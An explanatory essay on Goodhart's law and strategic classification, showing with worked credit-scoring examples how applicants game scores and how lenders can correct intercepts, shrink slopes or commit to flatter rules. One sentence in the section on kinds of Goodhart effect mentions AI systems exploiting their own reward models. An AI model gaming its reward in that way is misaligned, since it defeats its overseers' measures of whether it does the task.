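# Gaming a Predictive Score: How Goodhart's Law Sets Learners Against the People They Score, with Evidence from Credit and Lending

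## How a predictive score becomes a target

A predictive score is a statistical model's numerical estimate of something not yet known about a person or firm, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Banks, insurers, employers and landlords use scores to decide whom to accept and on what terms, so those being scored have a reason to change the model's inputs. As a result, a statistical pattern can weaken once somebody uses it to make decisions, an effect usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

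Suppose a lender fits a model to the records of 50,000 past borrowers and finds that people who used only a small part of their credit-card limits mostly repaid. It starts approving applicants partly on that basis, and people learn that a low card balance helps. Some applicants spend less and clear their debts. Others pay the card off the day before the lender checks and run the balance up again the day after, or get a relative to add them to an old, well-kept account. In their credit records, they all resemble the past borrowers who repaid, but only the people who really cleared their debts have become more likely to repay. The model was right about the past borrowers, but using it to approve applicants changed the mix of people with low balances.

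The lender is a learner, meaning whoever fits a model to data and uses its predictions to make decisions. The applicants are agents, meaning people or firms that can change what the learner observes and that gain from a more favorable prediction. The learner may want a model that fits past data, a model that still predicts well after people have responded to it, or knowledge of what causes people to repay. The applicant wants a high score. These four aims are easy to mistake for a single aim on historical data.

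Most lenders aim to predict repayment with little error, which does not require knowing causes. A lender can rely on the link between low balances and repayment without knowing why it exists. But once applicants respond to the score, a model that closely fits old records may not fit new ones. Knowing causes would help, but it cannot replace prediction. Losing a job causes missed payments, for example, but a credit file does not show who will lose a job next year. The applicant's interest matches the lender's only when the easiest way to raise the score is to become a better risk.

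### Inside a credit score

In the United States, three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, hold the data behind credit scores. *Consumer Credit Reporting Data* (Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2023) describes how tens of thousands of firms send the bureaus monthly records of what people borrow and repay, mostly by choice. The files cover roughly nine in ten adults.

The Fair Isaac Corporation introduced the first credit score in 1958 and its widely used FICO score in 1989, according to *Credit Scores* (2024). A rival, VantageScore, followed in 2006. Both scores come from a logit model, a standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes, which uses a person's credit file on a given date to estimate their odds of default over the next 24 months. Default usually means falling 90 days behind on a debt. The scoring companies then convert the logarithm of those odds to a whole number,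 typically between 300 and 850, with higher numbers for lower risk.

Because the scale follows the logarithm of the odds, the change in risk from a given number of points depends on the starting score. In an invented example, if every 50 points halve the odds of default and someone at 800 has a 0.5 per cent chance of defaulting, the chance is about 2 per cent at 700, 7 per cent at 600 and 24 per cent at 500. A lender therefore underestimates the chance of default by far more when a borrower near the bottom of the scale gains a hundred undeserved points than when one near the top does.

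The exact formulas for credit scores are secret, but the main factors are public. *Credit Scores* cites industry marketing material that attributes about 35 per cent of the variation in scores to payment history, 30 to amounts owed, 15 to length of credit history, and 10 each to new credit and the mix of credit types. The law bars the use of race and sex. Standard scores also leave out income and savings, so they depend almost entirely on how somebody has used credit. Gibbs and colleagues point out that, as a result, people may need credit in order to build credit, and so may use cards when they don't need the cash.

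According to *Credit Scores*, the size and interest rate of a loan depend mostly on the borrower's score, even for mortgages and car loans, which are secured by the house or vehicle. Some lenders also apply sharp cut-offs, so a few points can matter enormously to an applicant near one and make no difference to others. Hu, Huang and Simonov (2020), in *Credit Score Doctors*, found that borrowers become more likely to buy a house once their score crosses a cut-off into a higher band. Scores also matter outside lending. By the time Fellowes (2006) surveyed the field in *Credit Scores, Reports, and Getting Ahead in America*, credit reports and scores already affected insurance prices and people's chances of getting a job or renting an apartment.

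Applicants know a good deal about the score they want to raise, partly because the law requires disclosure. Score providers must publish the four most important factors, and a lender that turns somebody down must give its specific reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to decide on race, sex and certain other grounds, and applicants who don't know why they were refused cannot tell whether the lender broke that rule. They also cannot easily challenge a mistake in their file without knowing which entry did the damage. The Federal Trade Commission estimated in 2012 that 5 per cent of consumers had errors in their files that seriously harmed their access to credit. But applicants can also use the reasons for a refusal as hints about what to change.

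Gibbs and colleagues write that since the 2010s, banks, card companies and websites such as Credit Karma have increasingly offered people "educational" scores to monitor and improve, though these may not be the version a given lender uses. They also cite Mark Zandi of Moody's, who worries that the models may have lost some of their old meaning because people are "working hard to get them up". This is an economist's remark, not a measurement, but it describes what can happen when a predictive score becomes a target.

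A score rank-orders borrowers if higher scores mean lower risk, and it is calibrated if a given score keeps meaning the same risk. Either property can weaken without the other. For example, if every borrower gained 30 points overnight with no change in risk, the ranking would stay the same, but a 700 would now indicate the risk that a 670 used to.

Scores can also be inaccurate for reasons unrelated to gaming, so inaccuracy alone does not prove that anybody has gamed a score. *Credit Scores* compares a widely used score with a machine-learning model that predicts the same outcome from credit-bureau data on a million households. The score's bands were in the right order, with default rates of 68 per cent for deep subprime borrowers, 44 per cent for subprime and 22 per cent for near prime, but 41 per cent of consumers were in a band that did not match their actual risk.

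### Gaming and improvement

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with an example from school admissions. The number of books in the parents' house correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so a school might use it to choose pupils. Parents could then fill an attic with books nobody reads. The paper defines gaming as using methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules to gain an unintended advantage. For a lender, it is more useful to distinguish gaming from improvement by the outcome the model predicts. Gaming is changing an observed feature to raise the score without changing that outcome, while improvement is changing a feature in a way that also makes the outcome better.

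Card utilisation, the share of a credit limit in use, can fall through either gaming or improvement. A borrower games it by paying the card down just before the lender's check and borrowing it all back afterwards, which leaves their likelihood of default unchanged. A borrower who brings the balance down for good by spending less has improved, because they have smaller bills to meet if their working hours fall and so are less likely to miss a payment. Standard bureau data show only current utilisation, as Gibbs and colleagues note, so the two borrowers' files can be identical on the day of the check. Telling gaming from improvement formally requires a causal model of repayment, but more history helps in practice, and since 2013 the bureaus have sold "trended" data that add the previous two years.

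Changing a causal feature changes the outcome, whereas a proxy feature only correlates with it. Total debt is plausibly causal. A recent application for credit is more likely a proxy, because people short of money apply more often, but applying does not itself make anyone miss a payment. Lenders, as well as borrowers, can distort the record of applications. A "hard" inquiry by a lender appears on the file and lowers the score, while a "soft" one does neither. Some lenders now advertise that they avoid hard inquiries, which pleases their customers but, as Gibbs and colleagues observe, leaves other lenders with less information.

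Gaming usually costs something. The manipulation cost is what an agent pays, in money or effort, to move a feature away from its natural value, and the best response is the change that brings the largest gain in score net of that cost. Hardt and colleagues write this as choosing the features *y* that maximise

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

where *x* stands for the agent's natural features, *c* is the cost of getting from *x* to *y*, and *f* is +1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal. Going from refusal to acceptance is worth 2, so an agent moves only if the cheapest route to acceptance costs less than 2. Applicants already above the cut-off stay put, and so do those for whom the climb costs too much. The ones who move are those just short of the line, who then land on the right side of it, among borrowers who were there all along.

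The learner can fit a rule to clean data, collected before anyone had a reason to game the model, and apply it unchanged to agents who respond to it. This is called a naive rule. Goodhart bias is the difference gaming makes between a naive rule's prediction and the one it would have made from the agent's true features. A lender can instead refit its model each year on data from applicants who have already responded. It may eventually reach a retraining equilibrium, a rule that already fits best on the data that result from using it, so refitting leaves it unchanged. The lender can also work out beforehand how applicants will react and choose its rule accordingly. This is a commitment rule, known in game theory as a Stackelberg rule.

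The older defence against gaming is to keep the scoring method secret, and organisations often cite gaming as their reason for doing so, including in credit scoring. Hardt and colleagues doubt that the methods stay secret for long, because details leak and outsiders can learn a lot by watching who gets accepted.

### Goodhart, Lucas and Campbell

The idea predates machine learning and began in arguments over economic and social policy. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalled that between 1972 and 1974 the equations economists used to predict how much money people would hold failed in most developed countries. The failure was almost always worst for the measure of money that each central bank had chosen as its guide. He generalized this in what he called a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference: when a government tries to use an observed statistical regularity for control, "that regularity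 will collapse".

Goodhart thought the serious point behind his joke was the Lucas critique, which the American economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Lucas argued that the equations in an economic model summarise decisions people made under the old policy, and that people will decide differently under a new one. A model can therefore fit past data very well and still be useless for comparing policies.

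The psychologist Donald Campbell described a similar problem with social statistics, now known as Campbell's law: the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a schooling experiment in Texarkana, where contractors paid according to pupils' test gains taught the answers to questions on the final test.

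Lucas's argument explains the mechanism in credit. The weight a score gives to card utilisation reflects how people handled their cards when little depended on utilisation. Campbell adds that the borrowing itself may change, as when somebody takes out a card only to build a credit history.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in a 1997 article about audit in British universities. Her wording is more absolute than Goodhart's. He wrote only that a regularity "will tend to collapse" under pressure, as quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). How much accuracy a score loses depends on how much money or effort gaming takes, who has the means to do it and how the learner reacts. The strong form of the law, which Hardt and colleagues take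 to suggest that a classifier open to public scrutiny loses its accuracy altogether, therefore goes too far as a general rule.

### Which kind of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four kinds of failure under Goodhart's law. They use "regulator" to mean the party that relies on the metric; in lending, that party is the learner. The illustrative credit examples below are not from their paper.

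| Kind | What goes wrong | A credit example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting on an imperfect metric also selects for its noise | Some of the highest scorers are there partly by luck |
| Extremal | Selection reaches cases where the old relationship no longer holds | A model fitted to people with two or three cards meets someone with thirty |
| Causal | The regulator's own action breaks the link between metric and goal | A bank raises everyone's card limit, and utilisation falls though no customer has changed |
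| Adversarial | An agent with different goals breaks the link | An applicant pays off a card for a single day |

Gaming a credit score is mainly adversarial, though its mechanism is partly causal. The applicant changes the score without changing the chance of repayment, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation and list among the causal effects when the regulator does it. Their example is a teacher who alters grades, and a footnote adds that the case is different if the teacher is an agent rather than the regulator. The category therefore depends on who acts, even if the link between metric and goal appears to break in the same way. The categories can also overlap, since an agent can do damage by making regressional or extremal errors worse. In work on AI systems that learn from a reward model, such as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the same four categories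 describe a system exploiting its own reward, whereas in lending outsiders exploit the learner's model.

Within the adversarial kind, Manheim and Garrabrant separate agents who already have their own goals from agents whose goals the regulator has changed by offering an incentive. They call the second case a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Credit scoring falls between the two. Applicants wanted loans long before anyone scored them, and a lender sets a cut-off to sort applicants, not to reward them. But the cut-off gives somebody ten points short a reason to raise their score, much as a bounty would.

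## Theory: how much gaming distorts a score when everyone can game equally

Economists and computer scientists treat the conflict between lender and applicant as a game in which the learner moves first and so can commit to a rule. The learner publishes this rule, which turns features into a score or a decision. Each agent sees the rule and their own true features, then makes a best response. The learner applies the rule to the features the agents now show, and its error is the gap between its predictions and the true outcomes.

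*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) surveys models of this game. In some, agents care only about getting over a cut-off, as when a lender either grants or refuses a loan. In others, every extra point helps, as when a higher score brings a lower interest rate. Most assume that the learner knows what gaming costs, that all agents face the same costs, and that they respond exactly as the calculation predicts. In the models below, agents cannot change the outcome by changing a feature, so every response is gaming.

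### Jury and Contestant

Hardt and colleagues call the learner Jury and the agent Contestant. In the first version of their game, Jury knows how features vary across the population, who is truly qualified, and what every change would cost Contestant. Jury publishes a rule, and people change their features in response. Jury's payoff is the share of people whose classification after the change is correct for their original features. The highest payoff any rule can reach is called the "strategic maximum". In the second version, Jury knows only the costs and must learn the rest from examples that give people's true features and correct classifications. Jury succeeds if its rule is very likely to come within a small chosen margin of the strategic maximum.

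Jury can do this efficiently if costs are separable, which roughly means that every set of features has a price of its own, however the agent came by it. The cost of moving from *x* to *y* is then the difference in price, or nothing if *y* is cheaper:

*c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *g*(*y*) − *g*(*x*)}

In the school example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. If Jury publishes a complicated rule that accepts many different profiles, anyone who wants to get in will aim for the accepted profile with the lowest price. Since acceptance is worth 2, everyone whose current profile is priced less than 2 below that one gets in, and everyone further below stays out. The other details of the rule don't affect who is accepted, so Jury loses nothing by replacing the whole rule with a single cut-off on price.

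Finding the best cut-off is easy. In an invented example, a lender looks at one number, and clean data show that people above 10 repay and people below 10 do not. Raising the number by 1 costs an applicant 1, and applicants will spend up to 2 to get a loan. If the lender publishes a cut-off of 10, everyone above 8 gets over it, and the lender makes bad loans to those between 8 and 10. If it publishes 12, only people above 10 can get over it, so the lender accepts exactly the people it wanted, though those between 10 and 12 have to spend money to qualify. Hardt and colleagues propose an algorithm that does this with real examples. It tries a range of cut-offs, counts the mistakes each would cause if everyone within reach got over it, and keeps the one with the fewest.

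The method stays fast even when the true boundary between qualified and unqualified people is too complex for any efficient algorithm to learn, because Jury searches for only one number. But "near-optimal" means close to the strategic maximum, which may be low. If applicants can change a lender's most informative features without effort or expense, no rule can make use of those features, and the algorithm finds the best of the poor rules available.

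The guarantee does not hold for general costs. Accepting one profile lets in everyone whose cost of reaching it is low enough, qualified or not. When costs follow no simple pattern, these groups overlap in ways that make choosing profiles a combinatorial problem. Hardt and colleagues prove that getting within a small margin of the strategic maximum is then NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which most computer scientists doubt. The result holds even if Jury already knows the right answer for every person in the population.

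Jury might instead settle for a rule that no small change would improve, but finding one can be out of reach too. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that, even if a small change means reversing the decision on a single profile, finding such a rule is as hard as a family of search problems for which computer scientists expect no efficient general method.

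These are worst cases, and a lender with a simple score may never meet them. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, consider linear rules, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off. They also consider costs that depend on how far an agent changes its features. If the learner knows those costs, it can raise the cut-off by the largest gain in score that is worth its cost to an agent. The new rule then makes the same decision about every gaming agent as the old rule would have made about that agent's true features. The learner therefore loses no accuracy to gaming, as in the example with 10 and 12.

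### A linear score with quadratic costs

Nearly fifty years after his footnote, Charles Goodhart returned to the subject with the economist Christopher Hennessy in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023). They study a score that predicts a quantity instead of sorting people into two groups. The score is a starting number, called the intercept, plus each feature multiplied by its coefficient, or slope. A statistician estimates the intercept and coefficients from clean data on one group of people, then uses them to score a later group who can game the result.

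Take one feature with coefficient *b*, and suppose that moving it by an amount *a* costs (*c*/2)*a*². Costs of this kind are quadratic: the first small change is almost free, and each further one costs more than the last. The agent chooses *a* to maximise

*ba* − (*c*/2)*a*²

A small further step adds *b* to the score and *ca* to the cost per unit moved. The agent stops when these are equal, at *a* = *b*/*c*. The score has then risen by *b*²/*c*, and the cost is *b*²/(2*c*), half the gain.

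With *b* = 2 and *c* = 4, the agent raises the feature by 0.5, which raises the score by 1 at a cost of 0.5. Repayment is unchanged, because it depends on the true feature. A naive rule therefore overpredicts repayment by 1, which is the Goodhart bias. If the coefficient were −2, the agent would lower the feature by 0.5 and the score would again rise by 1. With several features, the bias is the sum of *b*²/*c* across them. Because the coefficient is squared, large coefficients account for most of the bias. Doubling *b* to 4 would double both the agent's change to the feature and the effect of each unit of change on the score, so the bias would rise to 4.

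The rise in score, *b*²/*c*, does not depend on the agent's true feature, so it is the same for everyone. The score therefore ranks people as well as before but is no longer calibrated. A lender that approves the top 60 per cent of applicants would choose the same people, while one that approves everybody above a fixed score would make more loans than it intended and expect too much of each borrower. In Hardt and colleagues' game, only people just short of the cut-off have a reason to game the score. Here everybody does, including people whose scores are already high, because every extra point benefits them.

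### What Ridge and Lasso penalties do

Statisticians often shrink a model's coefficients because large ones may reflect chance patterns in the training data. Two standard methods are Ridge, which limits the sum of the squared coefficients, and Lasso, which limits the sum of their absolute values and sets some of them to zero. Neither method was designed to counter gaming, but Hennessy and Goodhart show that both limit Goodhart bias.

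Ridge limits the sum of the squared coefficients. If every feature has the same quadratic cost *c*, the bias is that sum divided by *c*, so halving the limit halves the bias. Lasso corresponds to extremely steep costs, which are near zero for moving a feature by less than one unit and prohibitively large for moving it further. Every agent then moves each feature by about one unit, whatever the size of its coefficient, so each feature adds about the absolute value of its coefficient to the score. Lasso limits the sum of these absolute values.

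Analysts usually choose the penalty strength that predicts best on ungamed data. Someone who means to apply the rule naively should choose a stronger penalty, since that also reduces the bias. But this is a crude remedy. In the example, shrinking the coefficient from 2 to 1 cuts the bias from 1 to 0.25 but also halves the difference in score between a good risk and a bad one.

Ridge has a further weakness if some features are easier to game than others, because it applies the same penalty to all of them. Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026) examine this in *Strategic Feature Selection*, with the same linear score and quadratic costs. Their case is Medicare Advantage, an American programme that pays private insurers more for sicker patients, which gives them a reason to record extra diagnoses. They find that keeping a heavily inflated diagnosis and shrinking its coefficient is often better than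 dropping it, provided the diagnosis predicts medical costs well and the other features in the model are about as easy to inflate. Dropping it makes more sense if a feature that is harder to fake carries much the same information.

They tested this on simulated records for 5,000 patients. Choosing the features and the strength of the Ridge penalty together made the error after gaming about 40 per cent lower than using Ridge on all the features. The chosen model kept all the much-inflated diagnosis groups in the data, although health-policy researchers had proposed excluding them. The simulated gaming followed the theory's own formula, so the result is weak evidence of how real insurers would respond.

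### Correcting the intercept or the slopes

A learner that knows *b* and *c* can calculate the bias and subtract it, so it does not need to rely on penalties. In the example, it lowers the intercept by 1 and leaves the slope at 2. Agents have the same incentive as before, so they still move the feature by 0.5, which adds back the point the learner subtracted. The corrected score is a commitment rule, and its predictions are the same as they would have been on true features.

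One subtraction is enough because the cost depends on the absolute size of the change, so everyone moves by the same amount. Hennessy and Goodhart think the cost is more likely to depend on the percentage change for features such as those in financial statements. A firm with sales of £10 million can hide an extra £100,000 more easily than a firm with sales of £200,000 can. Under their version of this cost, an agent with true feature *x* moves it by (*b*/*c*)*x*. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 4, everyone inflates the feature by half, so the bias is largest for agents with the largest true features. The table shows this for three agents, with an intercept of zero.

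| True feature | Prediction on the true feature | Naive prediction, absolute costs | Naive prediction, percentage costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | 21 | 30 |

Taking 1 off every score repairs the third column but not the fourth, where the excess is 1, 5 and 10. The slope has to fall instead. A lower slope also gives agents less reason to inflate, so the learner needs the slope *s* that produces the right prediction once agents have responded to *s* itself. With quadratic costs that slope solves

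*s* + *s*²/*c* = *b*

For *b* = 2 and *c* = 4, the answer is about 1.46. Agents then inflate the feature by 37 per cent instead of 50, and 1.46 times 1.37 is about 2, the value of *b*.

Percentage costs can also put borrowers in the wrong order. Suppose a second feature has a coefficient of 1 and the same *c*, so agents inflate it by a quarter. A borrower with true features of 1 and 3 deserves a score of 5, and one with 2 and 0.8 deserves 4.8. After gaming, the naive rule gives the first 6.75 and the second 7. Agents inflate features with larger coefficients more, so the naive rule in effect gives those features even more weight. Ridge and Lasso suit this problem poorly because the bias now depends on the size of people's features as well as on the coefficients.

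Hennessy and Goodhart point out that the equation for the corrected slope may have no solution. This can happen with features that count against the agent. Suppose each unit of some debt should take 2 off the score, again with *c* = 4. As the learner puts more weight on the debt, borrowers hide more of it. The learner can take off at most 1 per unit of true debt, with a slope of −2, at which borrowers hide half of what they owe. A steeper slope takes off less, because borrowers hide even more.

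For cases without a neat formula, Hennessy and Goodhart propose a general procedure:

1. Choose a candidate set of coefficients.
2. Go through the clean training data and replace each person's features with the ones they would have shown if they had faced those coefficients.
3. Measure how well the candidate predicts the true outcomes from the altered features, then repeat for other candidates and keep the one with the smallest error, counting any Ridge or Lasso penalty.

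The procedure again gives the lower intercept with absolute costs and the lower slopes with percentage costs. The learner can run it before any gaming occurs. But the second step requires a model of how people respond, and if that model is wrong, the altered data will be wrong too.

### Agents pay to stand still

Correcting the score does not stop the gaming. After the learner lowers the intercept by 1, an agent who leaves the feature alone saves 0.5 but gets a score that is 1 too low. So everyone keeps spending 0.5 to get the score they would have had without any gaming or correction. Hennessy and Goodhart describe this as an inefficient equilibrium, in which the manipulation is wasteful and futile but any agent who stopped alone would be worse off.

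The learner has no incentive to reduce manipulation costs, since its predictions are accurate and it does not bear those costs. Hennessy and Goodhart compare its choice of Ridge penalty with that of a planner who cares about both prediction error and agents' costs. The learner picks the penalty that minimizes its error. Because error is nearly flat around its minimum, a slightly stronger penalty hardly affects accuracy, but it does reduce what agents spend on gaming. For example, cutting the coefficient from 2 to 1.8 lowers each agent's cost from 0.5 to about 0.4. The planner therefore always chooses a stronger penalty than the learner does. The estimator in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) includes an optional term for these costs.

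Agents spend more on gaming when it gets cheaper, because they do more of it. If *c* falls from 4 to 2, each agent moves the feature by 1 instead of 0.5 and pays 1 instead of 0.5. Raising *c* to 8 lowers the payment to 0.25 and the bias to 0.5. For features that an institution has to keep in its model, Kaur and colleagues suggest audits and stricter checks, which can make manipulation costlier.

Averaging several models also reduces the waste. Suppose one model puts a coefficient of 2 on the first of two features and ignores the second, and another does the reverse. With *c* = 4, either model alone leads each agent to spend 0.5. The average of the two puts a coefficient of 1 on both features, and the agent spends 0.125 on each, or 0.25 in all. Statisticians average models to make predictions more stable, so averaging may reduce the waste without making predictions less accurate. The saving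 is largest when the models rely on entirely different features, and it disappears when they are identical.

### Known costs, clean data and identical agents

All these corrections require the learner to know *c*. If it believes *c* is 4 when the true figure is 2, the bias is 2 but the learner subtracts only 1, so every score is 1 too high. If the true figure is 8, it subtracts too much and every score is 0.5 too low. Kaur and colleagues show that when *c* is uncertain, ridge with no intercept correction can be safer, though it is a cruder method. In one of their examples, the true coefficient is 1 and *c* could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2. An intercept correction based on a middling value of *c* adds as much as 1 to the average squared error, while ridge, which halves the coefficient, adds at most about 0.64. Ridge always loses some accuracy, but its smaller coefficient also reduces gaming,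 so uncertainty about *c* matters less.

Misjudging the costs of gaming can do more harm when the learner has to accept or refuse people. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that for any two different sets of costs of the kind they study, there is some population on which a rule that makes no mistakes under one set does no better than a coin toss under the other. That population is a worst case, but they also find large losses for an ordinary one, in which qualified and unqualified people form two bell-shaped clusters. The losses are especially large if there are many features and the learner misjudges the ones that are easiest to change. Assuming the worst about gaming can also do harm, because if gaming is harder than the learner assumes, the cut-off will be too high for some qualified applicants to reach. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recommend choosing the rule whose worst result over a range of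 plausible costs is least bad.

Hardt and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result. They took 7,076 user tips from Apontador, a Brazilian site for reviewing places, half of them spam, and gave their algorithm a deliberately inaccurate version of the costs that the simulated spammers faced. It still beat a support vector machine, a standard classifier that takes no account of gaming, even when there was only a little gaming. The two findings are compatible because Hardt and colleagues compared a rough guess about costs with ignoring gaming, whereas Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld compared it with knowing the costs exactly. A rough guess can be much better than nothing and still leave large errors. The spam test covers only one data set, with costs that the researchers made up.

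Clean training data may be just as hard to get, at least for a lender whose customers have watched their credit scores for years. Suppose each borrower in its files had already raised the feature by 0.5 without changing their outcome. A model fitted to those files would already have an intercept that is 1 lower. If the lender mistakes the files for clean data and subtracts another 1, it will score every new applicant 1 too low.

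The last requirement is that gaming costs everyone the same. A single lower intercept corrects every score only because each has risen by the same *b*²/*c*. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) shows that Hardt and colleagues' guarantee also fails when groups face different costs and the learner has to apply one rule to all of them.

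## Theory: what is lost when some people can game and others cannot

Real borrowers differ in how easily they can manipulate their scores, whereas Hennessy and Goodhart's basic case gives them all the same manipulation costs. Some have the savings to pay off a credit card before the lender checks, or a relative who can add them to an old account with a spotless record, and others have neither. Their scores therefore rise by different amounts, and a high score can mean either that an applicant is a low risk or that gaming the score is easy for them.

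Suppose a lender wants to predict a repayment index *y* = 2*x*, where *x* is a feature with a variance of 1. Half the applicants can change *x* at a quadratic cost with *c* = 4, and the other half cannot change it. Whether an applicant can change *x* is unrelated to their true *x*. The lender estimates a slope of 2 from clean data. When it publishes that slope, the applicants who can game raise *x* by 0.5 and their scores by 1. The average gain across all applicants is 0.5, so the lender lowers the intercept by 0.5. Its predictions are then right on average, but they are 0.5 too high for each applicant who games and 0.5 too low for everyone else, which adds 0.25 to the average squared error.

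No other intercept does better, because moving it helps one half of the applicants by less than it hurts the other half. Suppose two applicants both show the lender an *x* of 1. One cannot game and has a repayment index of 2. The other has gamed, with a true *x* of 0.5 and an index of 1. Both score 1.5, because the lender cannot tell them apart from the data. The score also ranks some applicants in the wrong order. An applicant who cannot game and has a true *x* of 0.8 should score 1.6 but scores 1.1, which is below the gamer, who should score 1.

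Applicants who game spend 0.5 to get a score 0.5 higher than they deserve, so they end up as well off as they would have been if nobody could game. The applicants who can't game bear the loss.

### Three ways to choose the slope

The lender can still change how much weight it gives the feature. At a slope of *b*, gaming raises the scores of those who can do it by *b*²/4. Once the lender has corrected the intercept, every score is off by *b*²/8 in one direction or the other, which adds *b*⁴/64 to the average squared error. A slope other than 2 also misstates the effect of the true feature, and that adds (*b* − 2)². Since the ability to game is unrelated to *x*, the two errors simply add up:

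added error = (*b* − 2)² + *b*⁴/64

At the naive slope of 2, the first term is zero and the second is 0.25.

A lender that refits its model looks for the slope that best fits the features people now show. Those features vary more than the true ones, because half of them have moved by *b*/4. Their variance is 1 + *b*²/64, while their covariance with *y* is still 2. The best-fitting slope is the covariance divided by the variance:

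2/(1 + *b*²/64)

After applicants have responded to a slope of 2, the formula gives 1.88. If the lender posts 1.88, people game slightly less and the next refit gives 1.90. Refitting soon settles at about 1.89 here, though it does not settle in every model. This is the retraining equilibrium, because the formula returns the same slope that the lender put in. The added error at this slope is about 0.212.

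The commitment rule comes from minimising the added error directly, with the applicants' response already inside the formula. Setting the derivative to zero gives

2(*b* − 2) + *b*³/16 = 0

and the solution is about 1.81, with an added error of about 0.204. A lender that refits treats the gaming in its data as a fact and fits around it, whereas a lender that commits counts the gaming its own slope will cause.

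The differences grow when gaming is cheaper. The table repeats the calculation with *c* = 1 for the half who can game.

| Rule | Slope, *c* = 4 | Added error, *c* = 4 | Slope, *c* = 1 | Added error, *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive slope | 2 | 0.250 | 2 | 4.00 |
| Retraining equilibrium | 1.89 | 0.212 | 1.36 | 1.27 |
| Commitment rule | 1.81 | 0.204 | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| Ignore the feature | 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

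With *c* = 1, a lender that keeps the naive slope, even with the right intercept, does no better than one that drops the feature. Refitting removes most of the damage in that case, and commitment removes about another 9 per cent.

### Using the feature less than the data recommend

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, the economists Frankel and Kartik (2022) explain why the lender gains by underweighting the features people show. They split the lender's error into two parts. Information loss is the error that would remain even if the lender made the best linear use of those features. Misallocation is the extra error from using them less well than that.

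At the retraining equilibrium there is no misallocation, by definition, so the whole loss of 0.212 is information loss. If the lender cuts the slope by 0.01 from there, people game a little less and information loss falls by about 0.0021. Misallocation rises by only about 0.0001, because it starts at its minimum, where a small change in slope has almost no effect on it. Further cuts reduce the total loss until the slope reaches 1.81, where information loss is 0.196 and misallocation is 0.008. At that point, the slope that best fits the applicants' data would be 1.90.

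Frankel and Kartik prove this for a broad class of cases. They assume that the learner uses a linear rule, that each agent moves the feature in proportion to the slope and to a personal gaming ability, and that the learner wants to know only the feature's natural value. Exactly one commitment rule is then best. Its slope is positive but smaller than that of every retraining equilibrium with a positive slope, and refitting the rule to the data it produces would always give a larger slope. If gaming ability is unrelated to the feature's natural value, the best slope is at least about 79 per cent of the equilibrium slope, however easy gaming becomes.

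A feature can remain informative even when some people can improve it more easily than others. In Michael Spence's 1973 signalling model, better candidates find it easier to improve the feature that others observe, so it still sorts them correctly. In lending, information is lost when differences in gaming ability don't correspond to differences in risk. Frankel and Kartik point out that it is also lost when many people reach a feature's limit, which can happen even if everyone is equally able to game. Card utilisation, for example, cannot go below zero, so borrowers who all game it down to zero look alike.

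Their advice can also reverse if the learner wants to predict gaming ability too. A college might want students who are good at preparing for tests, and a lender might find that people who study the scoring rules also remember their due dates. A steeper slope makes the observed feature more informative about gaming ability but less informative about the natural value. Under Frankel and Kartik's formula, with one choice of manipulation costs, a slope steeper than the equilibrium one is better once ability makes up more than about 38 per cent of what the learner wants to predict.

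Commitment helps most when the people with the worst natural features are the best at gaming. Gaming then squeezes everyone's features together. In an extreme case that Frankel and Kartik describe, nearly everybody shows the same value in the retraining equilibrium, which makes it almost as bad as ignoring the feature, while the commitment rule is almost perfect. Their equations for that case imply a commitment slope half as large as the equilibrium slope but twice the naive one. "Underweighting" therefore means using less weight than a refit would settle on, which can still be more than the weight fitted to ungamed data.

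### Why the promise is hard to keep

Suppose the lender promises a slope of 1.81 and applicants respond to it. The lender could then switch to 1.90 and cut its added error from 0.204 to 0.196. The gaming has already happened, so the lender no longer has a reason to keep the slope low, and in any routine check of the model against recent loans the low slope would look like a mistake. But applicants who expect the switch will game more from the start, and if they and the lender keep adjusting to each other, they return to the retraining equilibrium and its error of 0.212.

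Competition makes this worse because a bank with many rivals has little influence over how much people game, since applicants want a score that works everywhere. If it alone gives the feature too little weight, it misjudges its own borrowers and barely reduces gaming. Frankel and Kartik therefore read the retraining equilibrium as a prediction of what a competitive market will do, and they suggest that a government might improve accuracy by making every lender use a flatter rule. Lenders could also collude to adopt one. A single decision-maker is better able to commit, and Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested a commitment rule in a field experiment in Kenya.

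A lender can also ensure that it keeps a promise to ignore certain data by never collecting it. *Data Regulation in Credit Markets* models a lender that chooses to limit the data it collects when its practices are transparent, even though collecting more has no direct cost. If it collected everything, borrowers would manipulate more, and the data would become worse at predicting default.

### A score that hides the features

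*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) studies a less drastic way to constrain the lender. A scoring company sees several features of each applicant, commits to a formula and passes only the resulting score to the lender. The lender then makes its best estimate of the applicant's quality. The company wants that estimate to be accurate, while applicants want it to be high. Ball justifies modelling a single scoring company by citing FICO's market share of about 90 per cent.

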